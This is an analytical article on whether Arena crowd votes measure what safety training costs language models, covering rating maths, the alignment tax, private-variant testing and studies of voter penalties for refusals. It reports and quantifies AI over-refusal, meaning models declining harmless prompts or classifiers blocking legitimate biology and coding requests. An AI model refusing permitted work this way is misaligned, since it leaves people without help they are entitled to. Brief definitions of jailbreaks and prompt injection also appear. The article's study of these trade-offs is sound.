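# Do crowd preference votes fairly measure what safety training costs a language model?

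## How arena votes become a ranking

An arena is a public website where people compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site's operators use the votes to calculate a score for each model and publish a ranking by score. The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena, like the company that runs it.

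Some people use the table to estimate how much performance a model loses through safety training. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, admit what they do not know and resist attempts to trick them. When a model trained this way ranks below a less careful rival, whether the gap reflects such a loss depends on what the score measures.

### One battle

A visitor to Arena's site enters a request and receives two answers from unnamed models. The site identifies the models only after she votes, and it draws a new pair for her next request. Arena calls each such comparison a battle, and its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated on 20 November 2026, describes the steps. Visitors can also choose the two models themselves in another mode, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings.

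*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the project's founding paper, describes the basic design. The team offered no ready-made prompts because they wanted variety, and gave voters no marking scheme because they saw little hope of holding so many different people to one standard. Voters choose the better of two answers, which is easier than grading either one. Voters who could not decide could continue the conversation with the same two models until a winner emerged, or choose "tie" or "both are bad". The team filtered out conversations that contained a model's or company's name, since the name could reveal which model was answering. Moderation software flagged 3% of the requests as unsafe.

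A battle records a prompt, two answers and one of four verdicts, but not the reason for the vote. The visitor may have voted against the second letter because it got the law wrong, because it was curt, or because the model declined to write it, and all three votes look the same in the data.

### From votes to scores

Counting wins would not make a fair ranking, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. The pairings are not even random: Chiang and colleagues sent extra battles to closely matched pairs, where the result was hardest to call. They deal with this by using a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor a single number for its strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two numbers. On the scale the arena uses, it reads:

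P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ra − Rb)/400))

Here Ra and Rb are the two models' Arena scores. If the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and each model has an even chance of winning. Every 400 points of lead multiplies a model's odds of winning by ten. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 1,300 can't be interpreted without the other models' scores.

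The operators estimate the scores from the votes using logistic regression. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes the method. Each battle becomes a row of data, with +1 in the column for the model on the left, −1 in the column for the model on the right and zeros everywhere else. The result is recorded as 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. The computer starts from some set of scores, calculates the probability they imply for each actual result, and assigns a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. If the scores gave a model a 57% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.56 if it won and 0.84 if it lost. The computer then adjusts the scores until the average penalty is as small as possible. The published fit also weights each battle so that pairs who met unusually often do not dominate. Arena's "style control"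 adds columns to the same regression for features such as answer length.

With two models, the best-fitting scores reproduce the observed win rate. With fifty, the scores can usually only approximate the win rates, because each model has a single score to fit its results against all the others. Win rates from early 2024, published by Chiang and colleagues, offer a check on how well this works. GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its battles against an older GPT-4, which corresponds to a lead of 131 points. The older GPT-4 won 59% against Claude 2.1, a lead of 63 points. If strength is a single number, GPT-4 Turbo should lead Claude 2.1 by about 194 points and win 75% of their battles, and it won 76%. Results are less consistent for pairs with few battles. Mistral Medium won 73% against the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and only 60% against the smaller 7-billion one, but those figures come from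 just 51 and 40 battles, and the fit is partly meant to smooth out such accidents.

The regression's raw coefficients are small numbers on either side of zero. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe the last step as multiplying them by 400 and adding 1,000, to bring them into the range familiar from chess ratings, and they call the change "purely cosmetic". (The multiplier is 400 if the coefficients use logarithms to base ten, as the formula above does. For natural logarithms it is about 174.)

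Chiang and colleagues write mainly about wins and losses but note that their method extends to ties. The obvious way to include a tie is to enter it as a result of one half. The penalty for that result is smallest when the predicted chance is 50%, so every tie pulls the two scores a little closer together. The probability in the formula then becomes a win rate in which ties count as half a win. Votes for "both are bad" are harder to handle because the formula uses only the difference between the two scores and can't record that both answers were poor. Coding such a vote as a tie gives it the same effect as a tie between two good answers.

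### Reading a gap in points

The formula converts a rating lead into an expected win rate. For a 50-point lead, the exponent is −50/400, or −0.125. Ten to that power is 0.75, and 1/1.75 is 0.571, so the stronger model should win about 57% of its battles, which is odds of four to three. Ties can make the lead look even smaller. If 30 of every 100 battles are ties, the stronger model wins 42 and loses 28, which still gives 57% when each tie counts as half a win.

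| Lead in Arena score | Expected win rate (ties count as half) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 7 | 51.0% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Conversely, a win rate of p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)) points. A 51% win rate gives 400 × log10(0.51/0.49), or 6.95 points. Near an even match, each percentage point of win rate therefore adds about 7 points to the lead. That figure rises as the match becomes more lopsided, reaching about 19 points around a 90% win rate.

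Under this rule, a small change in results can move a model's score. Against evenly matched opponents, the score falls by 7 points if one battle in a hundred changes from a win to a loss, and by about 3.5 if it changes from a win to a tie.

Chance alone produces gaps of that size. In early 2024 the average model on the site had about 8,000 votes. With 8,000 battles between two equal models, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is about 1.1 percentage points either way, or nearly 8 points of score. For this reason, Arena has shown a "rank spread" beside each model's rank since November 2025. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose entire confidence intervals lie above its own. Its worst rank is the number of models, including itself, whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Two models with overlapping spreads are tied, even if the table lists one above the other.

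### From a Berkeley project to a company

The arena started as a student research project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, published the first ranking in its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (3 May 2023). It covered one week of voting and put an open model called Vicuna-13B first, with a rating of 1,169. The group initially used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game. By December it had over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models and switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the battles together. LMSYS's December 2023 update, also titled *Chatbot Arena*, says the group switched because the new method gave much more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals.

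The Next Web (2026) reported that the project incorporated in April 2025, with Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica as co-founders. By its own count, it had a little over 3 million votes that month. It began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025 and dropped the "LM" from its name in January 2026. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors by the end of June. These totals are not limited to chat. The 50 million votes that the company announced in January, in LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, covered images, video, search and web development as well as text.

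Researchers had good reasons to take the scores seriously. Most tests of language models use a fixed list of questions with known answers, and these questions tend to leak into the training text of later models. LMSYS (2024) gave this contamination as its reason for building another test, since a stream of new prompts from real people is much harder to learn in advance. Fixed tests are also of little use for requests with no single right answer, such as the letter to the landlord. Chiang and colleagues reported that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, and the team released votes and code for others to check.

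Developers can also use Arena to try out models before release by entering them under codenames. Google, for example, entered Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as "Nano Banana". In January, The Next Web (2026) described developers and labs consulting the rankings before releases and product decisions. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company also passes some visitors' feedback to developers to help them improve their models. Tastes that voters share can therefore influence the next generation of models as well as the rankings.

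Arena has recently begun to rank models on something other than preference. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, describes a new alignment leaderboard. It tracks whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task, most of which a voter glancing at two answers would miss.

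### What safety training is

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. At that stage it will continue almost any text, including a recipe for poison. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. Safety training is the part of this further training meant to make the model decline harmful requests, be careful or resist manipulation. It is often not a separate stage, and a single example may teach a model to be both helpful and careful. This is one reason it is hard to isolate what a model loses through safety training.

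The most familiar target of safety training is the harmful request, such as one for working malware, which the model should refuse. The difficulty is with requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer, which the model should answer.

Unwarranted confidence is a different problem because the request may be innocent. A model asked how two obscure drugs interact can make up a fluent answer. Developers train against this by rewarding the model when it answers "I don't know" or adds a warning to an answer it cannot fully support.

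People may also try to manipulate a model into behaving as it shouldn't. A user may wrap a forbidden request in a story (a "jailbreak") or keep insisting that a correct answer is wrong. A third party who never joins the conversation may hide instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, which is called prompt injection. Training that keeps a model's behaviour intact under such attacks is called robustness fine-tuning.

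These targets correspond to safety, honesty and robustness, three of the six categories in *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios. The other three cover whether a model manipulates people itself, accepts correction, and schemes. The researchers also found a general factor, meaning that a model that behaves well in one category tends to behave well in the others. That is encouraging for anyone choosing a model, but it makes it harder to isolate what a model loses from one kind of training, because models that differ in one kind of caution will usually differ in the rest too.

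A rating gap can have several causes, even when two versions of a model differ only in that one has had extra safety training. Suppose that version wins 47% of its battles against the other, with ties counting as half. The formula puts it 21 points behind. The training may have made it slightly worse at letters and code. Or it may write as well as before but decline six requests in every hundred, which would produce the same gap if it lost all six of those battles and had an even chance in the rest. It could even have lost more skill than the score suggests, if voters liked its more careful manner. Can votes show which of these happened? If they cannot, in what sense are the 21 points a cost of safety training?

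## What "the cost of safety training" can mean

In the plainest sense, the cost is a difference between two versions of one model. A developer gives one copy of the model safety training, leaves the other copy alone and sets both the same test. Whatever the careful copy loses is the cost. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce that loss, puts the definition in symbols:

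Δ = Φ(θpre; D) − Φ(θsafe; D)

Here θpre is the model before safety training, θsafe is the model after it, D is the test material and Φ is the scoring method. If the training helped, Δ is negative.

The meaning of Δ depends on D and Φ. If D is a set of mathematics problems and Φ counts correct answers, Δ is a loss of mathematical ability, but if D is the prompts visitors typed into an arena last month and Φ is the share of battles won, Δ is a loss of popularity with those visitors.

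The result also depends on which model counts as "before" safety training. The paper starts from a model that has only learned to predict text, which makes a poor chatbot, so almost any further training would raise its win rate. To measure how many votes a chatbot loses through safety training, a researcher needs a second chatbot trained the same way to be helpful but not trained to be cautious. Companies have little reason to build such a chatbot and even less to publish it.

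### The "alignment tax"

Researchers usually call this difference the alignment tax. The term entered the literature on language models in 2021 and 2022. Models were far weaker then than they are today, so the sizes measured are out of date, but the way researchers used the term is still instructive.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) has a short section called "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". The team had steered their models with a long prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, so they could run each test with and without it. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt, but changes in the test's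 formatting affected the results much more. The team warned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more than a prompt does.

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), followed about three months later. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on people's rankings of answers. The paper reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, but results on public language benchmarks fell slightly. Small models could lose more. According to *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023), a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues found that models below 10 billion parameters often deteriorated severely.

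In these studies, people generally preferred the trained model, and the "alignment tax" was a loss that their preferences did not reflect. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) likewise defines the term as improved preference accompanied by worse performance on other tasks. Using it to describe a fall in votes reverses that meaning.

Askell and colleagues also had early reason to doubt preference scores. Their contractors made about 6,000 comparisons between models of different sizes, and the resulting scores rose steadily up to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. The team did not believe the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the result on the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly.

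### Three costs in one win rate

Safety training can lose votes in three ways:

- **Capability cost.** The model still attempts a legitimate task but does it less well. It writes a duller letter or a buggier program.
- **Over-refusal.** The model declines a request that it should have answered, such as the question about killing a process on a Linux computer.
- **Displeasure at intended refusals.** The model declines to write malware, as its developer wanted, and the visitor who asked for it votes for the other answer.

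A win rate adds these together. Count a win as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0, and sort the prompts by what the careful version does with them. The fall in its win rate is then

change = p1·d1 + p2·d2 + p3·d3

where each p is a group's share of all prompts and each d is the average fall in the result on that group. This is just an average taken in three parts. It requires only that every prompt belongs to one group.

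Here is an invented example. A model wins half its battles before safety training, and the training has these effects:

| What the careful version does | Share of prompts | Fall on each prompt | Share × fall | Points of Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a legitimate task | 94% | 0.002 | 0.0019 | 1.3 |
| Refuses wrongly | 2% | 0.35 | 0.0070 | 4.9 |
| Refuses rightly | 4% | 0.30 | 0.0120 | 8.3 |
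| All prompts | 100% | | 0.0209 | 14.5 |

The win rate drops from 50% to 47.9%, a loss of about 14.5 Elo points. Reduced capability accounts for about 1.3 of those points. More than half the loss comes from refusals that the developer wanted.

The total also depends on what visitors ask. If only 1% of prompts should be refused instead of 4%, and ordinary tasks make up the difference, the same model loses 8.3 points instead of 14.5.

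Real votes are harder to sort than this. The record of a battle does not include a judgement on whether a refusal was right, so somebody has to read the prompts and decide, and reasonable people will disagree about some of them. d1 also depends on more than capability. Voters may mark down the careful version for adding a warning or sounding stiffer, even when its help is equally good. They may also prefer that style, in which case d1 can be negative even though the model has lost some skill. The falls of 0.30 and 0.35 are invented too, although voters do penalise refusals substantially.

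### From a lower score to a worse model

The argument that a lower score proves a loss of quality needs four premises:

1. The careful model has a lower score than the other one.
2. The gap is real. Chance did not produce it, and neither did changing voters, different opponents or selective publication.
3. The two models differ only in safety training, so the training caused the gap.
4. Voters mark a model down only when it does legitimate tasks less well.

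Together, these premises imply that safety training made the model worse at legitimate tasks. In the invented example, the first three premises are true but the fourth is false, so the argument fails. Most of the lost votes there are unrelated to how well the model performs the tasks it attempts.

A defender of the win rate can give up the fourth premise and change the conclusion so that "worse" means worse for the people who use the model. A customer who is refused an answer gets nothing, however capable the model is, and if she cancels her subscription, the developer loses the money whether or not the refusal was right. A measure that ignored her displeasure would rate the careful model too highly.

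Evaluators faced this problem in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had added classifiers, separate programs that screened each prompt before it reached the model. They blocked some requests and sent others to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), the evaluation company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. When every refusal counted as a failure, the score was 55.56%. The newsletter's editors argued that evaluators should ask how much of a model's capability "its users actually receive". Classifiers are not safety training, but either can leave a user without help on a chemistry question.

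The defence is sound for the developer's total loss, but that total depends on its particular set of users. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The safeguards would affect a chemist and an accountant very differently. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports a similar result for the model's later re-release, when Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier. The model scored roughly 10 points lower than in June on Mercor's software engineering test, but essentially the same on professional-services tasks. Mercor attributes the drop to harmless coding requests that the classifier sent to Opus 4.8. Users lose service when this happens, but Fable 5 itself need not have lost any skill.

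The defence also leaves out the people an intended refusal protects. When a model refuses to write malware, the person who asked for it can vote against the model, but the people whose computers it would have attacked have no vote. Developers sometimes knowingly accept users' displeasure. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company chose to block some legitimate biology requests because misuse could be catastrophic. Whether that choice was a good one depends on how much harm the safeguards prevent, which arena votes don't measure. LMSYS acknowledged in the arena's founding paper that the study assessed models' helpfulness but overlooked their safety, and thought a parallel mechanism might be needed for safety.

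Separating the three costs also helps a developer decide what to work on, which the 14.5 points alone don't show. A developer can reduce over-refusal by distinguishing harmful from harmless requests more accurately, and can address a capability cost by changing the training. Displeasure at intended refusals will remain as long as the model refuses, though a more tactful refusal may soften it.

### Why released models are a poor substitute

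The third premise fails for most comparisons drawn from a public ranking. Claude's record in 2023 is a less clear example of caution lowering a model's rating than it first appears. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), published that June, lists the first Claude at 1,178. LMSYS's December table lists Claude 2.1 at 1,118, which is 60 points lower.

The two tables do not share a scale, however. LMSYS had changed its rating method in between and added many new models, and the ratings of older models fell too. Claude Instant, Anthropic's smaller model, went from 1,156 to 1,108. The March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 lost 26 and 24 points. Measuring each Claude against these other models, within its own table, gives a fairer comparison:

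| Compared with | Claude 1, June | Claude 2.1, December | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant | +22 | +10 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, March version | +48 | +12 | 36 |
| GPT-4, March version | −49 | −83 | 34 |

Claude probably lost between 12 and 36 points, and sampling error adds to that uncertainty. Claude 2.1's rating alone, based on about 6,000 votes, had a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way.

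Even an exact figure would not isolate the cost of safety training, because Claude 2.1 differed from Claude 1 in more than caution. It came from a newer generation of the model, and Anthropic changed several things at once even between 2.0 and 2.1. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude 2.1 was much more likely than Claude 2.0 to decline to answer instead of stating something false. It also gave 30% fewer incorrect answers to questions about long documents. Arena voters would seldom have noticed the improvement on long documents, since their prompts averaged about 95 tokens, or some 70 words, but they could easily have noticed and disliked the model declining to answer more often.

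OpenAI's models also had unexplained changes in rating. In December 2023, the March version of GPT-4 was rated 1,201 and the June version 1,152. LMSYS offered three possible explanations: the visitors or their prompts had changed after July, the March version had never been compared with the newer models, or people actually preferred it. LMSYS put the March version back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. That made the first two explanations less likely, but it did not show what voters disliked about the June version. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 on the same dates, and its rating rose by 6 points.

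Voters can also become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model is better. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of fixed model versions. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. But the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

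That should reassure anyone who compares two versions directly in the same weeks, and it is a reason to distrust complaints that a model has declined since last year. Some of the drift can still affect the scores if the operators count "both are bad" as a tie. In fourteen pairs that Chen and colleagues could follow across both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If the stronger model wins 60% of the decisive votes and there are no other ties, that rise shrinks its lead from 59 points to 54.

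### The dispute over private testing

Selective publication threatens the second premise. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million battles and found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the arena and published only their preferred variant's score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena.

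Picking the best of several variants' scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because every score is partly luck. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097. The researchers also simulated picking the best score, but the paper reports the result inconsistently. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

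Arena replied that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024. It pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, and objected that the size of the simulated gain came from a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrived. It also promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

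Much of the difference between these figures comes from what each side included. If fifty equally good variants receive 3,000 votes each, each score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest variant will on average score about 14 points too high, or about 12 if three battles in ten are ties. Arena's estimate of 11 is close to this, so it is consistent with a gain from luck alone. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, so voters must actually like some variants more than others. The 38-point gap between the two larger Aya models suggests that such differences occur, but a single pair of scores, with margins of between 18 and 29 points, is weak evidence.

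Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck, but a real difference in popularity remains. Arena sees no harm in that, since it thinks a good test should help companies find their best model. This is a fair answer for a ranking of what voters like. It is less satisfactory for measuring the cost of safety training, because the comparison may be between the most popular of 27 variants from one company and another company's only entry.

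Companies can also tune a model to suit the arena's visitors. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, Arena-Hard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test has only 500 prompts and no human votes. Llama 4 is a more direct example. In a 2025 interview quoted by Simon Willison, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the released model ranked lower than the version Meta had tested because it lacked that version's arena tuning. Someone who knew only the two scores might have attributed the difference to added caution.

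Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every variant permanently. Arena's policy is to publish results only for models that the public can use. Yet a company's private variants may come closest to the comparison that the definition of cost requires, since they can share most of their training and be judged by the same voters in the same weeks. If two variants differed only in safety training, the company would know how many votes that training had lost.

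## How voters treat refusals

A company with two private variants can compare them directly, but outsiders have to use the votes that Arena has released and see how people voted when one response was a refusal. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, did this for 49,938 battles between models from 2023 and early 2024, and found that voters very rarely prefer a refusal to an ordinary answer.

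### Sorting the responses

The released data contained 57,477 conversations. Pasch kept only those in which the visitor sent a single prompt, so that no vote reflected a later attempt to persuade a model to answer. That left nearly 100,000 responses, two per conversation, which were far too many to read, and Pasch knew of no tool that could identify why a model had declined.

Pasch distinguishes ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as being unable to give today's gold price without live data. Pasch counted a response that gave both kinds of reason as ethical. A response that declined the request but suggested a legal alternative still counted as a refusal, while one that attempted the task with a caveat counted as a disclaimer.

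To train a classifier, Pasch searched the responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", found about 6,700 battles, and labelled both responses in 1,750 of them by hand. Pasch used most of the labels to train RoBERTa-Large, a fairly small language model that researchers often use to classify text. On the 20% of the labelled data held back for testing, the classifier chose the right one of five categories 88% of the time.

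All the figures therefore depend on one person's judgement. As a check, GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same 3,500 responses, and its agreement with Pasch was good but far from complete (a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When 50 of the disagreements were reviewed, the hand label was upheld in 49.

### The size of the penalty

The table below shows Pasch's results for the three main kinds of response. The last column counts each tie as half a win. The remaining 7% of responses contained disclaimers, which voters treated much more mildly than refusals.

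| Response | Share of responses | Won | Lost | Tied | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 51.5% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 35.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% |

Against an ordinary answer, refusals did worse still. Ethical refusals won 4% of those battles and technical refusals 13%.

The ties probably include votes for "both are bad". Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, counted these votes separately in a later set of arena votes and found 17% ties and 15% "both bad", together close to Pasch's 31%. The last column counts every tie as half a win, even if the voter thought both responses were bad, so it may overstate how well refusals did.

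The classifier's accuracy figure comes from a sample full of refusals and doesn't show how often the classifier mislabels ordinary answers as refusals. Ordinary answers outnumbered ethical refusals by 33 to 1, so even rare mistakes could fill the smaller category with answers that weren't refusals. The results suggest that this didn't happen much. When two ordinary answers are compared, each wins about 35% of the time. If a tenth of the supposed ethical refusals had been typical ordinary answers, those alone would have given the category a 3.5% win rate against ordinary answers, nearly all of the 4% that Pasch found.

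Pasch also ran a regression to separate the effect of a refusal from other influences on the vote. It controls for which two models were competing, how the other model responded, the length of both responses, and how closely each matched the wording and topic of the prompt. In this regression, an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. The drop for ethical refusals is larger than the raw gap between 36% and 8%, probably because two models often refuse the same prompt, and a refusal is less likely to lose to another refusal.

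The paper's main table gives the tie coefficient for ethical refusals as +0.005, which is evidently a misprint for +0.055, the value in the appendix. Every battle ends in a win, a loss or a tie, so the changes in the three probabilities must sum to zero. The table's other two changes are −0.375 for a win and +0.320 for a loss. With the appendix's tie value, the three sum to zero, but with the table's they sum to −0.050.

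If a tie counts as half a win, the penalty for an ethical refusal is 0.375 − 0.055/2, or about 0.35 of a win. The falls of 0.30 and 0.35 in the invented example were therefore realistic. Each percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 points of Arena score, so **each 1% of prompts that a model refuses on ethical grounds lowers its score by about 2.4 points**. For technical refusals, the drop is 1.3 points. Both figures compare a refusal with an ordinary answer of equal length, so they exclude anything refusals lose by being short.

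Refusals lower a model's rating only if it refuses more often than its rivals. A model that refuses 5 more prompts in every hundred than an otherwise equally good competitor should be rated about 12 points lower. Claude's rating fell by 12 to 36 points between June and December 2023. For ethical refusals alone to explain that drop, Claude 2.1 would have had to refuse 5 to 15 more prompts in every hundred than the first Claude did.

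Ethical refusals fare much worse than technical ones. Pasch suggests that visitors accept a technical limit as a fact about the system but hear an ethical refusal as a judgement on themselves. Zappavigna's (2025) analysis of how chatbots phrase refusals, *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, gives this some support, since it found that they tend to open with an apology and then raise the moral stakes. But the votes can't rule out a more mundane explanation, which is that ethical refusals are compared with better answers. If one model can't give today's gold price, the other probably can't either, and its answer may be visibly out of date. If one model refuses to write a rude joke, the other is more likely to have produced a good one.

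### Is the penalty a bias?

Whether the penalty for refusing is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it should measure only lost capability, the whole penalty is an error. If it should also count over-refusal, votes lost for refusing harmless prompts belong in the score, and only votes lost for correct refusals distort it.

Pasch ran every prompt that had drawn an ethical refusal through OpenAI's Moderation API, which checks text for violence, self-harm, hate, sexual content and illegal activity. It flagged 796 of the 2,655 prompts. The other 1,859, or 70%, included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of battles on flagged prompts, lost 43% and tied 45%. On unflagged prompts, they won 7%, lost 55% and tied 38%.

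The table uses these figures to divide the penalty roughly among the groups. Each group's share is its number of refusals multiplied by how far its win rate fell below the 51.5% for ordinary answers, again counting ties as half a win.

| Prompt | Ethical refusals | Win rate, ties as half | Shortfall | Wins lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 796 | 33.5% | 18.0 points | 143 |
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 26.0% | 25.5 points | 474 |
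| All | 2,655 | | | 617 |

Flagged prompts account for 143 of the 617 lost wins, or 23%. Using 50% as the baseline gives almost the same share. If the flag correctly identified the prompts a model should refuse, roughly a quarter of the penalty would come from voters disliking intended refusals, and the rest would be deserved for over-refusal.

Pasch interprets the milder penalty on flagged prompts as a sign that people accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate. That may be so, but these win rates do not control for the other model's response. The other model presumably also refused more often on flagged prompts, which would also produce fewer losses and more ties for refusals.

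The breakdown by type of content is weaker evidence. The 17% win rate for refusals of hateful prompts comes from 41 responses, or about seven wins. The rates for "illicit" and "illicit violent" prompts are also identical to the last digit, as are those for "sexual" and "violence" prompts, although the numbers of prompts differ. At least one of these matches looks like a copying error.

### What a flag can and cannot show

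The flag is informative. About 30% of refused prompts were flagged, roughly ten times the 3% that LMSYS reported for all requests, though the two counts may come from different versions of the software.

A flag doesn't mean that a model should refuse, and some of the 796 flagged prompts probably deserved an answer. The tool looks for kinds of content, and a murder in a short story is violent content. Pasch points out that the tool's sexual and violent categories don't cover illegal material, and that attitudes to sexual and violent content vary between cultures and platforms.

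The tool also leaves out some safety concerns. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses four categories of safety concern, including privacy violations and false information. Pasch lists neither among the kinds of content the tool flags. A request for a stranger's home address could therefore pass unflagged, even though most developers would want their models to decline it.

Many prompts don't show whether the person asking means harm. Zheng and colleagues wrote neutral questions and gave each one an innocent and a malicious motive. One question is about the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone. Someone might ask it to rescue a relative's family photos and messages, or to read someone else's private conversations. The wording is the same either way, so neither the model nor software that reads only the prompt can tell these people apart.

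The division of the penalty is sensitive to such mistakes because the unflagged group is so large. If models were right to refuse a third of the unflagged prompts, and voters punished those refusals like the others, intended refusals' share of the penalty would rise from 23% to 49%. If models were wrong to refuse a quarter of the flagged prompts and all of the unflagged ones, that share would fall to 17%. To get a much better estimate, somebody would have to read the 2,655 prompts, which is feasible because Pasch has published the classifier and the labelled data.

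### Does the wording matter?

If voters mainly dislike how models phrase refusals, developers could lose fewer votes by changing the wording and keeping the same refusals. Pasch looked at two features of the wording: length and textual similarity, which measures how closely the response matches the prompt in meaning. A refusal that discusses the request scores higher on similarity than a stock apology. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity went with a win rate 1.6 percentage points higher. The same increase in length went with a win rate 9 points higher, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way. Among technical refusals, the increase in similarity went with a gain of 2.5 points, and the increase in length went with no measurable gain.

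Nine points is a lot for a category that wins 8% of its battles. But longer refusals often contain explanations and alternatives, and the regression can't show whether voters rewarded these or the extra effort that a long reply suggests. It also compares refusals from different models to different prompts.

An experiment avoids that problem. Zheng and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States and gave each of them eight short exchanges with a chatbot. Participants chose topics, read a prepared question together with a motive for asking it, and saw a response that GPT-4o had written in advance. It was either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal. The researchers rotated these so that everyone saw each kind of refusal once, each with a different category of safety concern. Participants then rated the response on scales from 1 to 7, and the researchers' regression implies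 these averages:

| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Vague partial answer | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Refusal with reasons | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Bare refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

Participants were less satisfied with a bare refusal than with a full answer. Giving reasons or an alternative closed about a fifth of that gap, and the vague partial answer closed well over half. Participants rated one response at a time, so their ratings can't be used to predict win rates, but they rated every kind of refusal well below the full answer that it would often be compared with in an arena.

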